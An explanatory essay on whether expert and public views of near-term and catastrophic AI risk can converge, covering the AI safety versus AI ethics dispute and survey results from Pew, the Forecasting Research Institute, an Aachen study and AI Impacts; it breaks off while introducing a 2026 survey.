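# Whether Expert and Public Views of AI Risk Can Converge, and Whether Policy Needs Them To

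## Two kinds of AI risk and the claim that policy needs agreement about them

AI risk means the ways artificial intelligence (AI) could harm people. Near-term harms are those already happening or close at hand, such as hiring software that marks down applicants because of their sex, phone fraud that uses cloned voices, and the loss of jobs to AI. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale, through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

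Researchers, officials and members of the public weigh these dangers differently. Many people conclude that governments cannot make good AI policy until everyone involved understands the dangers in the same way. If they are wrong, governments that wait for agreement leave people exposed to those dangers needlessly.

### How the split arose

The two concerns have different origins. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace research on catastrophic risk, known as AI safety, to two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned that a machine far more intelligent than people could turn out wonderfully or disastrously, so work on controlling it had to start before anyone built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further and held that any such machine, if built with current methods, would escape control and cause human extinction. Computer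 scientists later recast these fears as engineering problems, such as how to keep a system from gaming the score its designers use to reward it, or how people can supervise work they cannot fully check.

AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and it studied systems already in use. Its researchers ask whether a system treats groups fairly, who is accountable for its mistakes, and whether people affected by its decisions can learn the reasons for them. When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to suspect a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher asks whose interests the goal served.

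The two camps were at odds well before the current AI boom. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) collects some of their exchanges. In 2016 the scholar Kate Crawford called worries about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Some on the other side suggested that the problems they worried about dwarfed any near-term concern. By 2018 Seth Baum was calling the factions "presentists" and "futurists", and a year later Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed ways to bridge the divide.

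Publication records show that the two groups mostly worked separately. Roytburg and Miller gathered 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them by keyword, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people from the same field. The separation is less complete than that figure suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score some 3,500 papers on how directly they engaged with the other field's positions and how far they combined the two sets of concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged and found only 32 papers that set out to discredit the other side. A paper on a narrow technical problem has little reason to discuss a rival agenda, so the high share of disengaged papers is better evidence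 that the fields rarely discussed each other than that they were hostile.

### The quarrel of 2023

The hostility became public in the spring of 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Within days the team behind "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, replied on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute. They wrote in DAIR (2023) that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. One of the team, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign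 citing their research*).

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at launch, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign. The organisers said they kept the statement brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text would let each signatory see how many others shared the worry.

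The extinction statement does not mention present harms. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers called it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel, but this did little to soften the replies to the statement.

Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two Oxford scholars, had already answered Hinton's earlier warnings by asking the public to recognise science fiction "dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. In June the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Alex Hanna and Emily M. Bender made the complaint most fully in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care, and accused corporate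 laboratories of steering regulators toward imaginary scenarios.

Their charge combines three claims that need separate answers. The first is that extinction is speculation, while the arrests are fact. The second is that attention is finite, so any given to one danger is lost to the other. The third is that AI companies gain from frightening talk because it advertises the power of their products and delays regulation of what they sell today.

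In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answered the evidence claim with a rule from ordinary safety practice. The more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable chance of a species-ending failure. By this rule, a critic who wants to set extinction aside must show that its probability is tiny, which is far harder than showing that it is uncertain. Price has less to offer on the attention claim. He grants that time and money are limited and recommends that regulators deal with both kinds of risk together, as Brauner and Chan (2023) also did in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Researchers have since run experiments on whether warnings of extinction crowd out concern for present harms.

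The dispute continues. In April 2026, Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compared AI companies to the cigarette makers of the 1950s. The cigarette makers responded to bad news by calling for more research, and he argues that AI companies respond by pointing to future dangers. A month later, Bender repeated the distraction charge to the BBC, according to the University of Washington Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

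### Four dimensions instead of two camps

Three years before the extinction statement, Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels because speakers use them to mean several things at once. They separated four of these meanings and treated each as a spectrum. Capabilities concerns whether a problem involves current AI systems or much more advanced ones. Impact concerns whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future. Certainty concerns how well people understand the problem, and extremity concerns how large the harm could be. A hiring tool that discriminates and a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help fall at different points on these spectrums.

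| Dimension | Biased hiring tool | AI-assisted pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Systems that employers can buy today | Current or somewhat stronger systems; no machine need outthink or escape its makers |
| Extremity | One applicant at a time, though a widely sold tool reaches very many | Possibly millions of deaths |
| Certainty | Fairly high: auditors can compare rejection rates between groups | Mixed: pandemics are familiar, but experts dispute how much AI would help an attacker |
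| Impact | A lost job now, and perhaps wider inequality decades later | Deaths within months, with social effects that could last far longer |

The pandemic counts as a "long-term" concern because of its size, yet it requires no great advance in technology and could happen soon. The hiring tool is a near-term concern that could have long-term effects, since discrimination that many employers automate could harden into a lasting inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two-camp picture leads researchers to neglect such long-run effects of present systems, and they focus most of their own work on them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) applies similar reasoning to extinction. It contrasts the conventional picture of one abrupt, decisive event with an accumulative path, on which smaller harms add up to a catastrophe.

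Careless labels also make people argue past each other. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable it is to work on the problem now.

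The four dimensions reflect different kinds of disagreement. Some disagreements are about values, such as whether people alive today have a stronger claim than people not yet born, or whether the worst off should come first. Others are about facts, especially the speed of AI progress. Still others are about what anyone can usefully do in advance. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet set foot.

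Prunkl and Whittlestone acknowledge that the scheme is limited because its dimensions are not independent. The largest harms tend to be the most speculative, and the tension between working on extreme problems and working on more certain ones may be driving the two communities apart. So the clusters do exist as groups of people, but they are a bad guide to which risks resemble each other.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) also objects to the two groups and lists many more, including security professionals, open-source developers, venture capitalists, libertarians, people in poorer countries, and "accelerationists" who want AI to advance faster. People disagree about whether companies hold too much power, whether intelligence can be measured, and whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and a person's answer to one question does not settle the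 others. People on the political left and right fall on both sides of the question about uncontrollable AI. Lazar and Nelson (2023), for example, took the new interest in AI safety seriously in their *Science* article *AI safety on whose terms?* but judged its technical agenda inadequate. Bender rejects the idea of two sides for a different reason. In a July 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, she called the notion of a "schism" between safety and ethics ahistorical.

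Bristow and colleagues accept that the disagreement is real. They trace many of the later disputes about urgency, money and regulation to one root difference, how likely people think it is that AI systems will escape human control. They worry that if people sort themselves into two camps, the division will become partisan.

### Three kinds of convergence

A call for "shared understanding" of AI risk can mean at least three things, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

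Estimates converge when people's probabilities for the same outcome move closer together. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 20% and another at 1%. After studying the same evidence, they move to 12% and 6%. Their estimates have converged, even if neither has changed their mind about what governments should do.

Convergence of priorities means that people come to agree on which risks deserve attention first. They can do this while giving different probabilities. By Price's rule, the forecaster who says 1% has as much reason as the forecaster who says 20% to put catastrophe near the top of the list. Agreeing on a probability doesn't guarantee agreement on priorities, because two people who both say 5% will still rank the risks differently if only one of them believes that help for the worst off comes first.

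Convergence on policy means that people come to support the same measure, whatever they think of the risks. In March 2023, for example, the "Stochastic Parrots" team rejected almost all of the pause letter's reasoning but agreed with its call for systems that mark synthetic media and record its origin, which the team had proposed two years earlier.

### The precondition claim

The precondition claim is that effective AI policy first requires a shared understanding of near-term and long-term risks. It has a stronger and a weaker version.

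The strong form of the claim is that sound policy is impossible without shared estimates of risk. The best argument for it is that rules impose burdens, which should be proportionate to the danger. A legislator who does not know whether the chance of harm is one in ten or one in a million cannot tell whether to respond with a ban, a licence or public information. People who disagree about the danger will also disagree about whether a law works, since a law written against runaway machines may do nothing for a rejected job applicant. A third argument concerns timing. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) describes the view that future AI systems, and the laws around them, may differ so much from today's that researchers should wait until things are clearer.

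Stix and Maas add that few people seem to hold that view deeply, and few defend the strong form as a whole outright in print. Similar positions are more common. Hanna and Bender demand that policy rest on solid research into harms. This requires evidence rather than consensus, but if lawmakers may act only on what solid research has established, they have to wait to address a danger that experts still dispute.

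The weak form says that shared understanding makes policy easier to pass and more durable. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's version, when the two fields ignore each other, their shared understanding stays shallow, priorities become harder to settle, and institutions run a greater risk of making ill-informed decisions. Stix and Maas argue that officials listen to a body of experts with a coherent agenda, but if the experts quarrel in public and compete for attention, officials begin to treat them as interest groups and give their proposals less weight. Timing matters here too, but now it favours haste, because Stix and Maas expect the framing of AI to become harder to change as public perceptions and commercial interests settle. A community that spends the early years divided may therefore miss its chance to influence it.

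Stix and Maas support this with three historical cases. In 2003, nanotechnology researchers fell into a public dispute that reduced their field to a caricature and may have weakened their influence on policy. Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed on common standards for recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes between organisms, and so helped to start an informed public debate. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles largely agreed on concrete goals, won over American officials, and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty that limited these weapons. Three selected cases cannot establish a rule, and the consensus that Stix and Maas stress in the missile case was about policy goals. They likewise propose that the two AI communities cooperate on selected measures while keeping their different reasons for supporting them, which lawyers call an incompletely theorized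 agreement.

The argument about durability is mostly about partisanship. Bristow and colleagues fear that an entrenched division between two camps would make the subject partisan and end in regulatory deadlock. They cite climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic as problems where division undermined the collective response.

One effective law, passed while its supporters still disagreed about the probabilities, is enough to refute the strong form. No single case can refute the weak form, so testing it requires comparing how measures fare when their backers share an understanding of the risk and when they do not.

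## How far apart AI experts and the public are, and why

There is no register of AI experts, so pollsters must decide who counts as one before comparing them with the public. Pew Research Center's 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* drew its experts from a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024. Some of the conferences covered technical research, and others covered business, policy, social science or ethics. Between August and October 2024, 1,013 people from the list answered an online survey after confirming that they lived in the United States and that their work involved AI.

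In August 2024 the pollsters also questioned 5,410 American adults from the centre's standing panel. The centre recruits the panel by drawing home addresses at random, so nearly everyone in the country has some chance of selection. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, party, education and other traits so that the results would describe American adults as a whole. They could not do the same for the experts, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession, so the expert figures describe only the experts who replied.

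### Where the two groups differ and where they agree

| Share who say that... | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| They are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
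| They are highly concerned that AI will weaken human connection | 37% | 57% |
| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| They are highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | 56% | about 60% |

The Pew Research Center found the widest gaps, about 50 points, over jobs and personal benefit. It also found large gaps over the economy, medical care, education and art, with experts more hopeful in each area.

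Experts and the public are each answering the question about personal benefit for themselves, so an AI researcher who expects to gain from AI and a cashier who expects to lose by it can both be right. Americans distinguish their own prospects from other people's. In an earlier survey described in Communications of the ACM, 62% of 11,004 adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers within 20 years, but only 28% expected a major impact on themselves.

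AI experts and the public agree about several near-term harms. Almost equal shares of each group worry about false information and biased decisions, and both groups worry about impersonation and the misuse of personal data. Only about one in ten in either group thinks AI will be good for elections, and few expect it to improve the news. So the experts' greater optimism comes mostly from the benefits they expect from AI, and much less from indifference to the harms that AI ethics researchers have documented.

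Experts and the public also lean the same way on regulation. Majorities of both fear that the government will do too little, and 62% of the public and 53% of the experts have little or no confidence that it will regulate AI effectively. The two groups can therefore want much the same thing from lawmakers even though they are 39 points apart on whether AI will be good for the country. This is only a loose form of convergence on policy, since the question named no particular law and the groups might disagree about the details of one.

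The public is not more pessimistic than experts about every occupation. About three quarters of each group expect fewer jobs for cashiers, but 62% of experts expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public is more likely than experts to expect losses among musicians, teachers and doctors.

Male and female experts also disagree, with 63% of the men and 36% of the women expecting AI to have a positive effect on the country. Men in the general public are also more optimistic than women, but the gap is narrower, at 22% to 12%. Since 56% of all the experts expect a positive effect, men must have made up roughly three quarters of those who answered. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been near 50%, so the surplus of men explains perhaps six or seven of the 39 points between experts and the public.

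Experts' trust in companies also varies with where they work. Six in ten experts at universities have little or no confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Both groups have similar confidence in the government, so the gap is specific to industry. One company employee told an interviewer that responsibility probably plays a smaller part than it should in what firms release and how quickly.

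### Worrying more while expecting less

The Pew Research Center mostly measured hopes and fears, while the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks for numerical forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the institute's three-year project, which surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers every month. The institute puts the same questions to about 1,400 members of the public and to superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term forecasts about world events.

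The public generally expects slower change than experts do. In the first wave of forecasts, experts expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours by 2030 and driverless cars to carry 20% of ride-share trips, while the public expected 10% and 12% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

The gap was still there in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. One question asked panellists to forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take skilled humans eight hours, as measured by a benchmark from the research organisation METR. Another used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the forecaster Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

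The table compares these answers with one from the next wave, published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute asked for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

| Forecast or opinion | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (median) | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
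| AI's impact by 2040 on the Richter-style scale (mean) | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 (median) | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Share expecting a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Compared with experts, the public here expects AI to be less capable and to have a smaller effect on society, and it gives about half the probability of a major disaster. Yet the public is the group least likely to say that AI will be good for the country. The superforecasters give the highest probability of a major disaster and have the most favourable overall opinion of AI.

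These answers are compatible because many of the losses people fear, such as weaker friendships or a job lost to cheap software, do not require a machine that outperforms every professional. Expected benefits also matter, because someone who expects little good from AI has little reason to accept even a modest risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progresses slowly, and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. The public also forecast fewer deaths under rapid progress, but with a smaller difference between the two scenarios.

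Bringing the public's estimates closer to the experts' could therefore increase alarm. The institute asked how likely AI is to kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, although experts disagree sharply about the worst outcomes. A person who adopted the experts' timetable for AI progress, and agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, would have to raise their own estimate of catastrophe.

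So far, the public's estimates have not moved closer to the experts'. The institute asked for ratings on the Richter-style scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which more than halved the gap between them. The public's mean rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

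AI progress so far has fit the faster forecasts better. The panellists also predicted the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The public's median answer was three hours, and the other groups' medians were slightly higher. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

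The size of the gap in opinion also depends on who represents the public. The institute and the Pew Research Center both asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years. Experts' answers were 57.5% positive in the institute's survey and 56% in Pew's, while the public's were 42.0% and 17%. The gap is about 16 points in the first survey and 39 in the second, so no single figure describes it well. The institute's public group consists largely of unusually engaged volunteers from earlier research, reweighted to resemble the population, and such people may think better of new technology. The surveys were also nearly two years apart and may have offered different answer options. Polls from the autumn of 2026 may show different levels again.

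### Why a small probability can feel like a large risk

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can call something very risky while expecting few deaths from it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues developed the psychometric model of risk perception, in which participants rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for the traits that go with a high overall rating.

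In one comparison, people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the American League of Women Voters and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed yearly deaths. The lay groups also estimated that nuclear power killed very few people in an ordinary year, but they were thinking of a single disastrous year when they ranked it.

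Slovic found that the traits of hazards that matter to lay people fall into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is strongest when people feel they cannot control a hazard, when it could kill many at once, and when those who bear the risk are not those who gain. Unfamiliar hazards are new, hard to observe, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing the importance of these traits. People who live in the path of hurricanes often judge the danger much as experts do, whereas lay people and experts differ markedly over nuclear waste.

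AI has many of the traits that produce dread and unfamiliarity. It is new, few users can see how it reaches its answers, and a small number of companies decide what to release. Over half of Americans in the 2024 survey said they wanted more control, as Slovic's account would predict.

Trust matters because most people cannot inspect a complex technology and have to rely on whoever manages it. Brauner and colleagues cite work on self-driving cars in which people who knew more about the cars trusted them more, and those who trusted them more saw less risk. With AI, 59% of Americans have little or no confidence that companies will develop it responsibly.

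In 1994, Slovic and Ali Alhakami reported that the more useful people think a technology is, the less dangerous they tend to think it is. In reality, danger and usefulness often go together, since societies put up with dangerous things such as cars because they are useful. Slovic attributed the pattern to the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their general feeling about it. In a later experiment, he and his colleagues told some participants only that a technology had large benefits. Those participants then tended to judge its risks to be lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risks.

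### How each group trades risk against benefit

In a 2025 preprint, Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany applied the psychometric model to AI. The journal *AI & Society* later published the study as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). The team wrote 71 short statements about the coming decade, some plausible and some speculative, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant received 15 at random and rated how likely each was to come true within ten years, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall. The researchers converted the answers from six-point scales to a range from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral.

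The researchers discarded incomplete and careless answers, which left about 1,100 German adults, whom a survey company had selected to match the population, and 119 academics who work on AI. They reached the academics through their own contacts and published email addresses. Most of the academics lived in Germany, 93 were men, and their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public. Eleven of the academics said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

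| Average rating (−100 to +100) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group. Expert status accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the four ratings taken together.

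The groups also ranked the 71 scenarios similarly. The correlation between their average ratings was 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for overall value, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in pattern. Both liked the idea of AI that makes medical diagnoses and feared its use by criminals. In *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, Petrova (2026) reports a later finding from the same project, that the scenarios fall into two clusters. Both groups mostly approved of supportive systems, such as health monitors, and were warier of autonomous systems that make political decisions or direct warfare, though the public was more inclined to see every autonomous system as a severe threat.

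The public gave much higher likelihood ratings than the experts to AI destroying humanity, escaping human control or making people lonely. The experts gave higher ratings to AI improving health, but also to AI favouring certain groups of people, one of the central near-term harms.

The experts' low rating for loss of control does not necessarily conflict with the 62% that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave to a major harm event, because the two questions are very different. The 62% is for an event that kills 50 people by 2050, which is far more likely than one that ends humanity within ten years. The data were also collected at different times. According to Petrova, most of the Aachen data come from early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release.

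Brauner and colleagues then used regression to test how well a person's ratings of risk and benefit predict that person's overall value rating. Regression finds the weights with which one set of ratings best predicts another.

| Weight in predicting overall value (standard error) | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −0.195 (0.056) | −0.361 (0.018) |
| Benefit | 0.623 (0.063) | 0.703 (0.018) |
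| Ratio of benefit weight to risk weight | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Share of variation in overall value explained | 55% | 82% |

If perceived risk rises by 50 points, an expert's overall rating falls by about 10 points and a lay person's by about 18. Both groups give benefit more weight than risk, but experts give risk less weight than the public does. The difference between the two groups' risk weights is almost three times its standard error, so it is probably real, while the difference between their benefit weights is small enough to be chance. The experts' ratio of benefit weight to risk weight, 3.2, is imprecise because there were only 119 experts, and values from about 2 to 7 would also fit the data.

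Petrova attributes the disagreements on particular topics to this difference in weighting. But calculations from the published figures show that it does not explain the gap in average opinion. If the public kept its own perceptions of risk and benefit but weighed them with the experts' formula, including its slightly negative starting point, its average rating would be about −20, almost the same as now. If the experts kept their perceptions but used the public's formula, their average would be about zero, slightly above their actual −4.

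The gap in average opinion therefore comes from differences in how the groups perceive the scenarios. With either group's weights, the difference in perceived benefit accounts for 70% to 80% of the gap that differing perceptions produce, and the difference in perceived risk accounts for the rest. This fits the American surveys, in which experts and the public shared many worries but disagreed about how much good AI would do.

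In the Aachen data, people who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less beneficial, as Slovic's affect heuristic predicts. The correlation was −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts, who may judge risks and benefits more separately.

Experts who thought the scenarios were more likely also rated AI as more beneficial (a correlation of 0.40) and more valuable overall (0.39). Among the public, likelihood and overall value were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Experts may be right that the likely uses of AI are also the good ones. Their enthusiasm may also raise their forecasts, or people who expect great things from AI may choose to work on it.

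### Whether the public merely lacks information

According to the information-deficit model, a common explanation for gaps like these, lay people fear a technology because they know too little about it and would share the experts' view if someone explained the technology to them. If that is right, convergence depends mainly on education.

Some evidence suggests that experts and the public disagree because they know different amounts about AI. Between 13% and 26% of Americans, depending on the occupation, told the Pew Research Center that they were unsure how AI would affect jobs, and a third could not say whether AI would harm or help them. The gap between expert and public forecasts for truck drivers looks like a simple difference in knowledge. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it, and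 another study in which people with greater technical competence trusted it more.

Brauner and colleagues also found that the public's average ratings of the 71 scenarios were close together, while the experts' ranged widely. They read this as a sign that the experts had a more nuanced view, which seems to favour the model. Part of the difference is probably noise. Each person rated 15 scenarios, so each scenario received about 25 expert ratings and more than 230 lay ones, and averages of 25 answers vary more by chance.

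The model predicts that information will calm people, but the public underestimates the speed of AI progress, the threat to truck drivers' jobs and the chance of a major AI disaster. Telling people what experts believe about these would give them more to worry about. It also wouldn't necessarily make them like AI more, since among the German public, expecting AI to do more soon had almost no connection with a favourable opinion of it.

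Knowing more does not always bring people's views closer to those of experts. In a 2024 study that Brauner and colleagues cite, people with more education, more interest in politics and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier, perhaps because they approached it more critically. Michael Siegrist and his colleagues compared the views of 375 lay people and 46 experts on another technology, nanotechnology, and concluded that the differences reflected values as well as knowledge. Lennart Sjöberg similarly concluded that attitudes and moral values shaped the perceived risk of nuclear waste more than understanding did.

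The divisions among experts are also hard to explain by a lack of information. The men and women in the 2024 sample had presented or published at the same set of conferences, yet they differed by 27 points on whether AI would be good for the country. University and company researchers differed by 21 points on whether companies would behave responsibly. Differences in speciality may explain part of this, since someone who studies bias will know more about it than someone who designs chips, but the results do not separate the experts by field.

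The surveys compare different people at one moment, and the Aachen experts differed from the public in age and gender as well as in knowledge. A direct test would instead measure the same people's views before and after giving them information.

The model is most plausible on benefits, where most of the gap in average opinion lies. How well AI can diagnose an illness is a factual matter, and someone who learns that it does so well might reasonably rate it as more useful. It is much less certain whether the gains will reach that person and improve their life, and information from experts would not settle that. Panellists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of summer 2026 doubted that the benefits of rapid progress would spread evenly across the world. The median expert expected rapid progress to lift American life expectancy from 79 to 95 years by 2100. But most groups of forecasters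 expected people worldwide to rate their lives at no more than about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 10 by 2040, compared with 5.44 now, however fast AI advances.

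## Why there is no single expert view to converge on

Published averages of expert opinion don't show how much experts disagree, and they depend on the respondents and the questions. Two large surveys of AI researchers produced headline figures that seem to contradict each other. In one, the typical researcher saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the other, only about 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry.

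### A probability and a worry

The 5% comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. It offered each of them $50 and told them only that the survey concerned the future of AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median, or middle answer, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

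The 3% comes from a University College London (UCL) survey that asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team read the answers and labelled them by topic. Malicious use was the most common topic, at 10.6% of 3,718 answers, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. The response rate was only 4%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which the group defends its own methods against critics.

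| | AI Impacts, 2023 | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers had to give | A probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Their greatest worry, in their own words |
| Headline result | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | 3.4% named existential risk |
| What the percentage measures | How likely respondents think the outcome is | How many respondents named the topic |
| Response rate | 15% | 4%, according to AI Impacts |

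The two percentages measure different things. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually end humanity or take away its control of its future, and is almost sure that AI-made falsehoods will distort the next election. She would answer 5% if asked for the probability of extinction or loss of control, but would name misinformation if asked what worries her most. If every researcher thought as she does, AI Impacts would report a median of 5%, and the UCL team would find nobody naming existential risk.

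The open question also misses people's second concerns, so the low shares of UCL answers mentioning bias (4.5%) and privacy (4.0%) are poor evidence that AI researchers dismiss either. The results also depend on how answers are labelled. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together the four labels cover at most 10.4% of the answers, since some answers carried more than one label. Grouping them would put these fears level with malicious use, but combining the topics about misuse and overuse would also raise their share, to nearly a quarter.

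AI Impacts' own respondents show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. So the group whose median estimate for extinction was 5% called for serious concern most often about a near-term harm.

The UCL result is good evidence that extinction is not most researchers' greatest worry. Karanam goes further in the article's title, writing "Our survey suggests not" in answer to whether researchers are concerned. The data cannot show that, because researchers can be concerned about extinction without it being their greatest worry.

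The AI Impacts result is good evidence that many researchers do not consider the risk of extinction negligible, but poor evidence that the risk is 5%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that AI experts have no track record in predicting machines with general human ability, so nobody can check how well their probabilities match outcomes.

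The wording of the question also affects the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. The group asked for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. The group asked to consider every way AI advances could cause such an outcome gave a lower answer, even though that risk includes loss of control and so must be at least as high.

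Grace and colleagues found a larger effect in forecasts of AI progress. The researchers they surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a million-fold depending on how they were asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds for other rare events.

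### The survey published in 2026

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers researchers gave in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. After excluding people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 replies.

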